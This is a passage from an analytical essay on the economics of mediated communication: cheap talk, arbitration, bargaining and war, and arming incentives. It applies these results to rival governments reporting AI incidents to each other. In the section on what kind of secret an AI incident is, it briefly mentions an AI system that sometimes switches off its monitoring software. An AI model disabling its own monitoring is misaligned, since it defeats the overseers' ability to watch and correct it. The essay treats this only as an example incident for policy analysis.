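S₀ cannot be negative, so the loss cannot be less than b(1 − b)/3. A rule reaches this limit exactly when a sender with nothing to report always gets the response it wants, b. Everything depends on this one sender because truth-telling links each sender's loss to its neighbour's and obedience fixes the total, which leaves only one number to choose.

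The rule for b = 0.2 passes this test because a report of zero always leads to a response of 0.2. The noisy channel for b = 1/4 described earlier also passes, since mild messages lead to a response of 1/4. Goltsman and colleagues found that every optimal rule involves some randomness, except at the isolated biases where direct talk is just as good.

The formula also shows why nothing helps when b is above 1/2. Truth-telling means that average advice cannot fall as reported severity rises, and obedience means that advice averages 1/2 overall. Advice after a report of zero therefore averages at most 1/2. The sender wants b in that case, so S₀ is at least (b − 1/2)². The formula then gives a loss of at least 1/12, which is the receiver's loss without any communication.

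The table compares the receiver's average losses. Its last column is for an arbitrator, a third party whose decision the receiver must carry out.

| Bias b | No talk | One round of direct talk | Best mediation | Best arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| 1/8 | 0.0833 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0130 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 1/4 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
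| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 1/2 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Arbitration does much better than mediation at every bias below 1/2. The best arbitrator gives the sender whatever response it wants, up to a ceiling of 1 − b. At b = 0.1 the receiver then overshoots by 0.1 in most situations, but it never has to guess. The sender gains even more, since its average loss falls from 0.040 under the best mediation to less than 0.003. A mediator can't copy this rule, because a receiver advised to respond with 0.5 would work out that severity was 0.4 and respond with 0.4. Goltsman and colleagues proved that the best arbitration rule uses no random noise, since a binding decision already stops the receiver from acting on what it infers.

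Most of what two governments lose at low levels of conflict comes from the receiver's freedom to respond as it likes, and noise recovers very little of that loss. Binding arbitration would remove that freedom, but it would mean letting a rival decide, up to a generous ceiling, how far to hold back one's own AI programme. A government seems unlikely to agree to that, so mediation is probably the more realistic alternative to compare with direct talk.

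### How much mediation improves on a single message

The formula for the receiver's loss also shows why neither noise nor a mediator adds anything at isolated biases such as 1/8. The formula also applies to direct talk, so the gap in loss between one round of talk and the best mediation is always S₀/3. With N messages, S₀ equals (1/(2N) − Nb)², which is zero only when b = 1/(2N²). At b = 1/8, the milder of the two messages covers severities from 0 to 1/4 and leads to a response of 1/8, which is what a sender with nothing to report wants.

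Jain and Roy derived the size of the gap at every bias. It is zero at these isolated points and peaks between them. The peaks shrink quickly as the bias falls. The peak at b = 1/12 is only about 0.0023, one-ninth of the peak at b = 1/4. The points where the gap is zero matter little in practice, since no government could measure its bias that precisely.

Jain and Roy also asked how much the two sides should find out about their own disagreement. In their model, the bias depends on an outside fact that neither side knows but that a public study can reveal before they communicate. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.15. If both sides know only the average, 0.125, the receiver's loss from imperfect advice is 0.03646 with or without a mediator. If a study reveals the true bias first, the average loss rises to 0.03708 under direct talk but falls to 0.03625 under mediation. Learning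 more about the conflict never makes advice worse on average with the best mediator, but it can under direct talk, because the messages lose more precision when the bias turns out to be large than they gain when it turns out to be small. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that governments using a mediator have less reason to be guarded about how far apart they are.

### Talking longer, with a shared lottery

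In 2004, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in *The art of conversation* that two rounds of direct talk can convey more than a single message if the two sides also hold a lottery together. They could each name a number from 1 to 9 at the same moment, add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by nine. If either side picks at random, every remainder is equally likely, so the other cannot tilt the result. Economists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

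When b = 0.1, the sender says whether severity is above or below 0.2, and at the same moment the two sides hold their lottery. If the sender says "below", the receiver responds with 0.1. If the sender says "above", the lottery determines whether the conversation continues. With probability 4/9 it ends there, and the receiver responds with 0.6, the middle of the remaining range. Otherwise the sender adds whether severity is above or below 0.4, and the receiver responds with 0.7 or 0.3 respectively.

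A sender at exactly 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. If it says "below", it gets 0.1 and loses 0.04. If it says "above", it has a five in nine chance of getting exactly 0.3 and a four in nine chance of getting 0.6 and losing 0.09, so its average loss is also 0.04. Every sender at a lower severity prefers to say "below", accepting a slightly weak response to avoid the risk of a much too strong one. The receiver's average loss is 0.0300, the same as under the best mediation.

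Goltsman and colleagues proved that two rounds of this kind match the best mediator at every bias up to 1/8, and that between 1/8 and 1/2 no conversation with a fixed number of rounds does. For a conversation to match the mediator, a sender at severity zero must get a response of exactly b, and so must senders at all severities between 0 and 2b, but no others. A sender just below 2b wants a response of nearly 3b, so b is too weak for it by about 2b. If it claims to be above 2b, it can steer the conversation so that the response is never higher than (1 + 2b)/2. At b = 0.2, a sender just below 0.4 wants almost 0.6. It would get 0.2 by being honest and at most 0.7 by exaggerating, so it exaggerates. The exaggerated response is bad enough to deter it only when b is 1/8 or less.

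A mediator avoids this problem by keeping its lottery secret. In a conversation, both sides see the result of the lottery, so the receiver knows whether the lottery cut a warning short. With a mediator, the receiver can't tell whether a mild report was mild to begin with or was a serious one that the mediator toned down, so it responds more strongly to every mild report.

Direct talk can still help in the middle range. Goltsman and colleagues describe another equilibrium, from Krishna and Morgan, that improves on silence for biases up to about 0.35, although nobody had shown whether it was the best available. They suspected that talk of unlimited length would also fall short of mediation for biases above 1/8, but they had no proof.

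The lottery also depends on both sides stopping when it ends the conversation early, even though at b = 0.1 both would gain on average from one more exchange. If they expected to continue anyway, the threat that keeps mild senders honest would disappear. Two delegations in the same room might well find it harder to stop talking than to accept a mediator's silence.

The third party may not need to hear the secret. *The art of brevity* (Alonso and Rantakari, 2022) cites a result by Andreas Blume that a single message can do as well as the best mediator if a device sends each side a private signal before the sender learns anything. For example, the third party could give each side a sealed codebook in advance and play no further part. The sender's book lists one word out of thousands as the alarm. The receiver's book lists the same word fifteen times in sixteen and a different one the rest of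 the time. A sender with a mild report picks any other word at random. The receiver treats the alarm word in its own book as an alarm and every other word as mild, and neither side knows whether the books agree.

### When the disagreement grows with the danger

So far we have assumed that the sender always wants the same amount of overreaction, even when nothing is wrong. That fits a government that wants its rival to slow down regardless. It fits less well if the two governments agree that harmless faults need no response but disagree more as the danger grows.

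Suppose the sender wants a response of 1.5θ while the receiver still wants θ. The average bias is 1/4, and a constant bias of that size would make one round of direct talk worthless. With this varying bias, direct talk can use an unlimited number of messages, with dividing lines at about 0.27, 0.07, 0.02 and so on towards zero. The receiver's average loss is 1/30, or about 0.033, roughly half the 0.0625 that the best mediator can achieve with a constant bias of 1/4. No mediator can improve on direct talk here, because a sender whose θ is zero already gets exactly what it wants.

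Alonso and Rantakari proved this for a whole class of conflicts, including those where the bias grows linearly and vanishes in some situation. Whether a mediator would help therefore depends on more than the size of the disagreement. It also depends on whether there is some situation both sides would handle the same way. If two governments would respond identically to a trivial fault, they may do best to talk directly, using an agreed severity scale with fine grades at the bottom. But such a scale is coarsest where the danger is greatest, because everything above 0.27 gets the same message.

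### Yes-or-no decisions

A mediator can't help either side when there are only two possible responses, such as shutting a system down or leaving it running. This is true however large or small their disagreement is.

This is because the sender's situations fall into two groups, those where it wants a shutdown and those where it doesn't. A sender that wants one will make whichever report gives the highest chance of a shutdown, and a sender that doesn't will make whichever gives the lowest, so the mediator can learn only which group the sender is in. If the mediator blurs even that, its advice to shut down will sometimes follow a report from a sender that wants the system left alone, and the other way round. The receiver will follow both kinds of advice only if it prefers a shutdown when the sender is more likely to be in the first group and prefers to leave the system running when that is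 less likely. It would then be even more willing to comply if the groups were not mixed at all. The sender can therefore tell the receiver directly to shut the system down or leave it running, and the receiver will do so. The sender gets its way every time, and the receiver does at least as well as it did with the blurred advice.

In all the earlier examples where noise helped, the receiver had a third, middle response. In the game about shared dangers and private setbacks, that response was to carry on as before. Without it, the sender would ask for joint precautions in both situations, and the receiver would learn nothing. Losing half the warnings would not help, because the receiver would treat every silence as a likely setback and exploit it.

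Few real shutdown decisions are all-or-nothing. A government can also limit what a system does, watch it more closely or suspend it for a week, and blurred advice can help it choose among these options. It therefore makes sense for anyone setting up a mediated channel to keep partial responses available. If a treaty allowed the receiver only full shutdown or no action, the mediator would add nothing.

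Private information on the receiver's side can also bring the benefit back. In *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026), an innovator proposes a bundle of projects to a firm, and only the firm knows how good its alternatives are. The innovator therefore faces a probability of acceptance, which can take any value between zero and one. If the firm learns which of two projects will pay off, it can concentrate its efforts on that project, so the bundle is worth more to it than if it had to split its efforts. Corrao and Dai showed that in games like this, under some further conditions, a mediator makes both sides better off on average than any direct talk could. A government weighing a shutdown might be in a similar position if its rival doesn't know how costly the shutdown would be.

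Even with two responses and no such secrets, a mediator can serve an outsider. Suppose a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and both sides want only dangerous systems shut down. The receiver gains 1 by shutting down a dangerous system and loses 2 by shutting down a safe one, compared with leaving it running. Direct talk gives both sides what they want. A mediator could instead advise a shutdown after every report of a dangerous system and half of all reports of a safe one. The receiver would still be just willing to obey, and the sender would still report honestly, since reporting a safe system as dangerous would make an unwanted shutdown certain. Shutdowns would rise from half of all cases to three quarters. Neighbouring countries exposed to the risk might welcome that, but the two sides would rather talk directly, so they would use such a mediator only if they had no other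 channel.

### What mediation needs in general

The models so far assume particular payoffs. Corrao and Dai looked for a general condition in games where the sender cares only about the response, not the situation. In direct talk, such a sender must get the same payoff from every message it uses, because otherwise it would send only the best one. With a mediator, the sender's payoff may differ between messages, as long as every report it makes to the mediator gives it the same payoff on average.

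Their example is a seller on an online platform. The product suits either mainstream or specialist customers, and only the seller knows which. There are two mainstream buyers and one specialist, and each buys if the chance that the product suits them is at least one third. The chance that the product is for specialists is one in six. If the seller talks to the buyers directly, it can expect two sales at best. Under the best platform rule, if the seller reports a specialist product, the platform announces "could suit either" five times in eight and "specialist" otherwise. If the seller reports a mainstream product, the platform announces "could suit either" one time in four and "mainstream" otherwise. All three buyers buy after "could suit either", two after "mainstream" and one after "specialist". The seller averages 2.25 sales whichever report it makes, so it has no reason to lie.

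The announcement that loses sales makes the favourable one believable. This works because the seller's payoff first rises and then falls as buyers become more convinced that the product is for specialists. Corrao and Dai showed that a mediator can help the sender only if the payoff rises and falls in some such way, and that in most games with a finite set of responses this condition is also sufficient. A government that wants its rival to be as alarmed as possible therefore gains nothing from a mediator when the only question is whether a danger is real. It could gain if alarm backfired beyond a certain point, for instance if a rival that was certain of the danger did something the government feared.

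If the platform could check the product itself, the seller could average 2.5 sales, more than when the platform relies on the seller's word. Corrao and Dai proved that, in their setting, this gap is unavoidable whenever a mediator that verifies the facts would do better for the sender than direct talk.

This limit may not apply when the sender's payoff depends on the situation itself. *The Value of Mediated Communication* (Salamanca Lugo, 2016) works through a 1985 example from Forges with two equally likely situations, H and L. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

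| Situation | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 6 |
| L | 0, 6 | 6, 4 | 4, 0 |

Without a mediator, the receiver always chooses the second response, and the sender averages 3. Suppose a mediator relays the sender's report correctly only two times in three. The receiver is then willing to choose the third response when it hears H and the second when it hears L. The sender reports honestly and averages 4, which is as much as it could get if the mediator verified every report.

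The receiver still averages 4. It would average 4.5 if the mediator always announced L after a report of L and announced H after only half the reports of H, and the sender would still average 4. In the Crawford–Sobel model, the two sides rank all such rules in the same order before they know the facts, so it doesn't matter whose interests the mediator has in mind, though in other games it can matter a great deal.

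Another of Salamanca Lugo's examples shows how much a mediator can add. A financial analyst knows whether markets are good or bad, and an investor chooses one of three portfolios. Each cell lists the analyst's payoff first, then the investor's.

| Market | First portfolio | Second portfolio | Third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −3 |
| Bad | −1, −3 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A mediator can meet both the truth-telling and the obedience condition and still leave the receiver, here the investor, much worse off than an honest conversation would. If good markets have a probability of one in ten, honest direct talk is possible and gives the analyst an average payoff of 0.1 and the investor 0.3. The mediator that is best for the analyst recommends the second portfolio, the analyst's favourite, nine times in nineteen when markets are good and four times in nineteen when they are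 bad. Otherwise it recommends the portfolio that is best for the investor. This raises the analyst's average payoff to 0.57 and lowers the investor's to 0.02.

*The value of mediated communication* (Salamanca 2021), the published version of this work, gives a general test of whether a rule is the best for the sender. The method assigns a weight to each temptation to lie. In the example, an analyst in a bad market is tempted to claim that the market is good. To allow for this, the method takes each portfolio's value to the analyst in a good market and subtracts about 4.7 times its value to the analyst in a bad market. The first portfolio's value rises from 1 to 5.7, because an analyst in a bad market would strongly prefer that the investor not choose it, and the second portfolio's falls from 3 to −6.5. With the right weights, the truth-telling conditions can be dropped and the problem becomes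 the easier one of a mediator that can verify the facts. The weights also explain why the best rule, with only two situations to cover, needs a third recommendation to make the other two credible.

All these results assume that someone chooses the rule before the sender knows the facts. Salamanca, in *Mediation Design by an Informed Party*, studies what happens if the sender chooses it afterwards, when the choice can reveal the facts. If a government suddenly proposed a mediator that tones down bad news, its rival would suspect bad news and might stop following the mediator's advice. To keep its secret, the government would have to propose the same rule whatever it had found, even when that rule suited it badly. Two governments that want to use a mediator are therefore better off agreeing on the rule before either has anything to report.

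## When both sides have something to hide

The discussion so far has assumed that one government has a secret and the other only has to decide how to respond. But rivals usually both have secrets, so each must decide what to admit while guessing what the other is hiding. A mediator therefore has to get both governments to report honestly.

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) presents the best-known model of this problem. Two countries dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. Each is either strong or weak, and only the country itself knows which. They can agree on a division, or either can start a war, which destroys part of the prize. Suppose each country has an even chance of being strong, and war leaves 0.7 of the prize. A strong country that fights a weak one takes all 0.7, while equally matched countries get 0.35 each on average.

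If the countries knew each other's strength, they could always find a division that both preferred to war. But a strong country that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 0.525 from fighting (0.7 half the time and 0.35 the other half), so it turns down an even split. If strong countries get more than half, weak ones will claim to be strong.

### How the mediator keeps both sides honest

Each country reports its strength to the mediator in private. The mediator then proposes a division or walks away, following a rule that both countries know. If it walks away, or if either country rejects the proposal, the countries fight. The best rule for this case is set out below, as given in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020). In that paper's experiment, mediation increased honesty but not peace.

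| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong country and 0.3 for the weak one five times in eight, and an even split three times in eight |
| Both strong | Proposes an even split half the time and walks away half the time |

The rule works mainly because the mediator sometimes proposes an even split between unequal countries. Out of every 16 disputes that a strong country enters, it faces a weak rival in eight, and the mediator proposes an even split in three of those. It faces a strong rival in the other eight, and the mediator proposes an even split in four. A strong country offered an even split therefore knows only that its rival is weak with probability 3/7. If it fights, it gets 0.7 against a weak rival and 0.35 against a strong one, which averages exactly 0.5. It is just willing to accept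 the split, so the rule meets the obedience condition, but it would have fought if it had known that its rival was weak.

The truth-telling condition also holds with equality, because a weak country expects 0.4375 whether it is honest or claims to be strong. If it is honest, it gets 0.5 against a weak rival and an average of 0.375 against a strong one. If it claims to be strong, it averages 0.625 against a weak rival and 0.25 against a strong one, where it gets half the prize if the mediator makes a proposal and nothing if the mediator walks away. War breaks out only when both countries are strong and the mediator walks away, which happens one time in eight, so the probability of peace is 0.875.

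The countries could instead declare their strength to each other and use a shared lottery to decide whether the talks succeed. A strong country that learns its rival is weak will not accept less than 0.7, so an honest weak country gets 0.3 against a strong rival and averages 0.4 across both kinds of rival. A weak country that bluffs gets 0.7 from a weak rival. To deter bluffing, the talks must fail four times in five when both countries claim to be strong. The overall probability of peace is then 0.8.

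A weak country loses less by admitting its weakness to a mediator in confidence, because a strong rival often doesn't find out. Compared with direct talk, a weak country's average share against a strong rival rises from 0.3 to 0.375, and the share a bluffer can take from a weak country falls from 0.7 to 0.625. Because countries gain less from bluffing, a smaller threat of war is enough to deter it.

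Binding arbitration would do no better than mediation here. The best arbitrator would always give a strong country 0.625 against a weak one. A mediator cannot propose that division, because the strong country would infer that its rival was weak and fight for 0.7. But the mediator's mixture of 0.7 and 0.5 also averages 0.625, and Hörner and colleagues proved that the two methods always give the same probability of peace in their model. Arbitration loses the advantage it had in the Crawford–Sobel model because here the mediator only has to stop a strong country from fighting.

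How much the mediator adds depends on how common strong states are. The next table keeps the same payoffs. Its second column uses a simple bargaining game from *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019). In that game, both sides state their demands at the same time and fight if the demands add up to more than the prize.

| Chance that a country is strong | Peace without talk | Peace with direct talk | Peace with the best mediator |
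|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below 0.4, a strong country would refuse an offer of half because it would think its rival too likely to be weak, so the mediator cannot hide anything and does no better than direct talk. Above about 0.57, strong countries are so wary of each other that they accept an even split without communication. The mediator helps only between those values, and it helps most near the top of the range.

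The direct-talk figures between those limits are for the best equilibrium in which both countries tell the truth. Hörner and colleagues proved that equilibria in which countries sometimes lie cannot match the mediator either. Their simulations suggest that a second round of talk would not help, but they have not proved that longer conversations would also fall short.

### Why the mediator has to walk away

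When both countries are strong, war gives each of them 0.35 and an even split would give each 0.5, yet the mediator abandons half of these disputes. If it always proposed an even split in these disputes, a weak country could average 0.5625 by claiming to be strong, compared with 0.4375 by being honest. Every country would then claim to be strong, and the mediator couldn't tell which ones were. It could only propose an even split to everyone, which strong countries reject.

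The mediator therefore has to be able to commit to walking away. Hörner and colleagues conclude that without this commitment, a mediator may do no better than direct talk. An arbitrator without it would do even worse, since the countries would never agree to take part. Real mediators may find this promise hard to keep, because they have to break off talks just when a settlement is within reach.

Strong countries can cheat too, by posing as weak to find out whether the rival is weak and then attacking if it is. In the case above, this gains them nothing. But if war leaves less than two thirds of the prize, the best mediator sometimes has to propose an uneven split to two weak countries, because an impostor could learn too much about its rival if the split were always even. A mediator for AI incidents would face a similar danger if a government reported minor incidents mainly to learn about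 its rival's troubles.

### When the secret is the cost of conflict

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) reached the opposite conclusion about mediators who travel between the two sides and meet each in private. In its model, both countries know who is likely to win a war, but each has private information about how much the war would harm it.

In their example, country A demands a share of a prize worth 1, and country B accepts or fights. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.4. War would cost A 0.1 and B either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. B expects 0.5 from fighting if its cost is low and 0.1 if its cost is high. A can demand 0.5, which B always accepts, or 0.9, which B accepts only if its cost is high. The larger demand gives A an average of 0.6, so A makes it and war follows half the time.

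B wants A to believe that B's cost is low, and it gains even more from that belief if its cost is actually high, because it would get 0.5 instead of 0.1. A mediator faces the same difficulty, because however much it blurs the reports, a B with high costs will make whichever report more often leads to the smaller demand.

Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for any bargaining procedure in which a country can always choose war over a settlement, whatever the mediator's own preferences. Their proof replaces the mediator with direct talks between the two countries. They declare their costs openly, run a jointly controlled lottery to choose the outcome the mediator would have chosen, and both refuse to settle if either departs from the result.

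The replacement works because learning the rival's cost does not change what a country would get by fighting, which depends only on its chance of winning and its own cost. A country that would accept a settlement without knowing the rival's cost would also accept it after finding out, so the mediator has nothing useful to hide. In *Mediation and Peace*, by contrast, a strong country that learns its rival is weak expects more from fighting and may reject a settlement it would otherwise have accepted. Economists call the rival's strength an interdependent secret, because it affects both sides' prospects, and its cost of war a private one. Hörner and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to this difference.

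The theorem depends on a severe threat, though. If either side ignores the lottery, both must be ready to reject a settlement they would prefer to war. Governments that did not believe this threat might still find a mediator useful.

The theorem also assumes that the mediator knows only what the parties tell it. Fey and Ramsay contrast this with a 1990 mission to India and Pakistan, when the American envoy Robert Gates shared findings from US intelligence and war games to persuade both sides that neither would gain from war. But such intelligence is easier to gather about armies than about a leader's resolve.

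The theorem also assumes that each side already knows its own position. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who meets privately with each party and helps it gradually work out what a settlement is worth to it. In their model, repeated meetings always make an efficient settlement possible, but a single round does not always do so. This could matter soon after an AI accident, when a government may not yet understand how serious the accident is.

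Whether any procedure can guarantee peace also depends on which kind of secret the countries have. *Mechanism design goes to war* (Fey and Ramsay, 2009) shows that a fixed division of the prize is enough if only the costs of war are secret. Each country gets a share equal to its chance of winning, which is always more than it could expect from fighting once the costs are subtracted. If strength is secret and the costs of war are low enough, no procedure can guarantee peace, even if a third party can punish the countries by taking away part of the prize.

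In the worked case, two strong countries each expect 0.525 from war, for a total of 1.05, which is more than the whole prize. An outsider willing to add 0.05 could give each country 0.525 every time, and neither would have a reason to fight. A mediator with no money to add has to accept some risk of war.

### What kind of secret an AI incident is

A secret about an incident is interdependent if learning it would change what the rival could expect without cooperation between the two governments. The secret about the AI system that sometimes switches off its monitoring software is interdependent whether or not the rival's systems have the same flaw. If they do, the news changes what the rival can expect from running them. If only the reporting country's systems have the flaw, the news changes what the rival could gain by exploiting it. A mediator may therefore have something useful to hide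 in either case.

Other facts about an incident are closer to private secrets. They include how much the government would lose by shutting the system down, how embarrassed its leaders would be and how long they could resist pressure at home. A rival that knew these things might demand more, but it would be no better off if the talks collapsed, so blurring them should help less. The two kinds of secret can overlap, since a government that can't tolerate a shutdown may have hospitals or a power grid that depend on the faulty system. A rival could exploit that dependence, which would make the secret interdependent.

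The model in *Mediation and Peace* still only partly fits two governments with similar AI systems. In the model, two countries compete for a fixed prize, and they can both gain only by avoiding war. The two governments can also both gain from repairing a shared flaw, which gives them a reason to be honest that the model leaves out. The model applies best when the governments are bargaining over something like limits on computing power and each is hiding whether recent failures have weakened its position.

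### How expected talks change the incentive to arm

All of this assumes each side's strength is fixed, but countries decide whether to arm partly based on how they expect disputes to end. Meirowitz and colleagues add an earlier stage to the model, in which each country secretly decides whether to pay to become strong. A war between two strong countries is the main penalty for arming, so talks that prevent such wars can encourage countries to arm.

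Suppose arming costs 0.125 and the other payoffs are as before. Without talks, half of all countries arm. A strong country then averages 0.525 and a weak one 0.4, a difference exactly equal to the cost of arming. War breaks out whenever both countries are strong, which happens a quarter of the time.

Now suppose direct talks settle one in ten disputes between strong countries. A weak country gets the same as before, so arming breaks even only if a strong country still fights half the time. That requires more strong rivals, so the share of countries that arm rises to 5/9. The probability of war rises to 5/9 × 1/2, or about 0.28, even though each dispute between strong countries is less likely to end in war.

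A mediator reduces both arming and war, because it improves the position of the weak. If half of all countries still armed, a weak country would average 0.4375 under the best mediator and a strong one 0.525. The difference would no longer cover the cost of arming, so fewer countries would arm. Working through the formulas for all three arrangements gives these results:

| Arrangement | Chance that a country arms | Chance of war |
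|---|---|---|
| No talks | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Direct talks that settle one in ten disputes between strong countries | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Best mediator | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The mediator tries only to settle the current dispute, but it also discourages arming. When it reduces what a weak country gains from pretending to be strong, it also reduces what that country gains from becoming strong.

Meirowitz and colleagues prove the result about direct talks only for a limited range of arming costs, from about 0.114 to 0.14 in this example. They also assume that countries cannot see each other arm, and leave open what effect spying or inspections would have. The finding is therefore better evidence that talks can backfire than that they usually do. If governments expected to settle AI crises with little loss, they might take more risks to get ahead, and counting the crises settled through a channel would not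 reveal this.

### Several governments, each with its own secret

An international body would have more than two members, and each would act on its own information as well as report it. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, November 2026) studies such groups. Each player knows a fact about itself, reports it to a mediator, receives private advice and then chooses an action. Each player wants to do more when the others do more, as with firms that raise their prices when competitors raise theirs.

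A player's report affects both what the other players do and how much the mediator tells that player in return. The mediator can therefore use information to reward a player for admitting something it would rather hide. Suppose firms report whether demand for their product is high or low. If they all report low demand, the mediator sometimes announces this, and otherwise it reveals nothing. Reporting low demand gives a firm a chance to learn about its competitors, but they charge lower prices on average as a result. A firm that reports high demand benefits from their higher prices but learns nothing more.

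This works only if the players that want to do more also benefit at least as much as others when everyone else does more. Firms with secret demand meet this condition, but firms with secret costs do not. A high-cost firm wants to charge more, yet it earns less on each customer it gains from a competitor's high price. Low-cost firms would therefore gain most from pushing up others' prices, so they would pretend to have high costs. Dai and Merotto prove that no mediator can convey any information in such cases, however the costs are distributed.

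Even when the condition holds, some player's situation must be far enough from the average. Suppose two firms have no production costs. Each loses half a unit of sales for every unit it adds to its own price and gains a quarter of a unit for every unit its competitor adds. The paper's formula requires the lowest possible demand to be less than a fifth of the average. Otherwise, even a firm with the lowest demand would rather push up its competitor's price than learn about it.

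In this example, a mediator can convey information even though simultaneous public announcements convey none. With public announcements, a firm hears the same news whatever it says, so it has no incentive to admit low demand. Each firm's demand is a private secret because it affects the other's profit only through the prices they choose. Fey and Ramsay's result that mediators add nothing when secrets are private is therefore specific to the kind of bargaining they studied, as they acknowledge.

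For governments, the action might be how cautiously to develop AI, if each finds caution more worthwhile when others are cautious too. A government that has discovered serious faults in its own systems may want to slow down, and may gain more than others if its rivals also slow down. That would meet the first condition. A government that uses little AI may also find caution easy, but a failure that spreads between countries would harm it less, so it may care less about what others do. If the governments' secrets were mainly of this second kind, the mediator would learn nothing from their reports.

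Leaving members out makes it harder to keep the rest honest, because the mediator can influence fewer players and has less information to offer in return. When mediation works in this model, every participant does at least as well as it would without communication, whatever its secret.

Agreeing on the mediator's rule in advance is sometimes not enough. Dai and Merotto describe firms that keep the quality of their product secret, where higher quality raises both demand and costs. For some combinations of these effects, the firms would gain by giving a mediator direct access to their data before they knew what it contained. Once they know, no rule can get them to report it honestly. Governments in that position would have to open their incident records to the mediator before they knew what the records would show.

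## Whether a mediator can be trusted to keep to its rule

The results so far assume that a mediator always follows its announced rule. A real mediator is a person or organisation that may have views about the dangers reported to it and may be able to act on them. Governments would want a neutral mediator, but "neutral" can mean that it has no stake in what the receiver does, that it keeps reports secret, or that it is committed to following its rule even when the rule gives a bad result in a particular case.

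A mediator may have some of these qualities without the others. A clerk with no interest in AI may gossip, and a body devoted to AI safety may keep every secret but still edit the reports. A mediator that doesn't care about the outcome loses nothing by either following or breaking its rule, so a small favour from one side might sway it. A mediator with ties to one side may still behave fairly, and Carnevale and Choi argue in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* that such a mediator can be effective, especially if it is even-handed.

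### The temptation to pass on a serious report

The main objection to relying on commitment concerns the mediator's staff. A body that receives warnings about AI will probably employ people who care about AI accidents. When the rule requires them to tone down a serious report, they will be able to pass it on at full strength without anyone noticing. Both governments can foresee this. If all these premises hold, the mediator is no better than direct talk.

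Under the rule for a sender with a bias of b = 1/4, the mediator tones down one in ten serious reports (those above 1/6). The receiver responds with 7/12 to a strong message and 1/4 to a mild one. If the mediator, like the receiver, wants the response to match the severity, it would rather pass a serious report on unchanged. Severity averages 7/12 after a serious report, so toning the report down, which lowers the response to 1/4, nearly triples the expected loss, from 0.058 to 0.169.

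If it always does so, the receiver can again take a mild message at face value, and senders start to exaggerate. The dividing line then falls to zero and messages convey nothing, as in direct talk at this bias. The average loss rises from 1/16 back to 1/12.

The mediator has then defeated its own purpose, since it also prefers a loss of 1/16 (0.0625). But even a mediator that agrees with the rule is tempted to break it. If both governments believed it was toning reports down while it secretly passed on every serious one, the average loss would be only 0.053, the outcome a safety-minded mediator would like most.

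A different rule would not solve this. *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction …* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) reports the economist Maxim Ivanov's result that a mediator who shares the receiver's goals and is free to choose its messages cannot improve on direct communication.

The objection is much weaker if the mediator gives in often but not always. The next table shows the results at b = 1/4 when both sides know how often the mediator actually tones down a serious report.

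| Share of serious reports toned down | Dividing line | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.0625 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.0637 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.0704 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.0783 |
| None | 0 | 0.0833 |

A mediator that breaks its rule nine times in ten when it should tone down a serious report still tones down one serious report in a hundred, which preserves about three fifths of the benefit. An office might manage that if a few of its duty officers follow the rule exactly. The figures are the same if the mediator always follows the rule but the receiver learns of nine in ten of the toned-down reports, so much of the benefit also survives frequent leaks.

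Other cases allow fewer leaks. In the game about shared dangers and private setbacks, full honesty requires a loss rate of at least 30%. A mediator that is supposed to drop half the warnings can therefore pass on or leak at most two in five of the warnings it should drop.

When several governments report at once, they may still communicate some information without anyone committing to a rule. Dai and Merotto compare their mediator with simultaneous public announcements of this kind. The announcements can be informative when the members' interests are suitably aligned, but only if the most extreme member's situation is further from the average than it would need to be with a mediator.

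### Reputation over many cases

A mediator that expects to handle many reports has a reason to keep to its rule. Suppose one breach would become known and end all trust in the channel. At b = 1/4, obeying the rule when it requires toning down a report raises the mediator's loss by 1/9. A working channel reduces the average loss by 1/48 per report, so the mediator does better to obey if it expects at least six more reports.

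A breach of the rule is hard to detect. Under the rule, three quarters of messages are strong, and the share rises to five sixths if the mediator passes on every serious report unchanged. A receiver that only counted strong and mild messages would need about 150 messages to have a four in five chance of noticing the breach, if it accepted a 5% risk of accusing an honest mediator. It could notice sooner if the true severity always came to light later. Under the rule, a third of mild messages are toned-down reports of something serious, so eight accurate mild messages in a row would look suspicious. But a mediator that never toned anything down would take about 48 reports to send eight mild messages.

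Concern for its reputation is more likely to keep a mediator honest in a busy channel for ordinary faults than in one for rare emergencies. This concern is weakest when the mediator expects a catastrophe, because it then has little reason to worry about the channel's future. Kydd, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a desire to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome only a limited amount of indifference or bias.

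Publicity could make breaches easier to detect. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators from democracies are more credible because a free press is more likely to expose deception. But a journalist who could show that the mediator had broken its rule would probably also have learned what the governments reported.

### A mediator whose bias offsets the sender's

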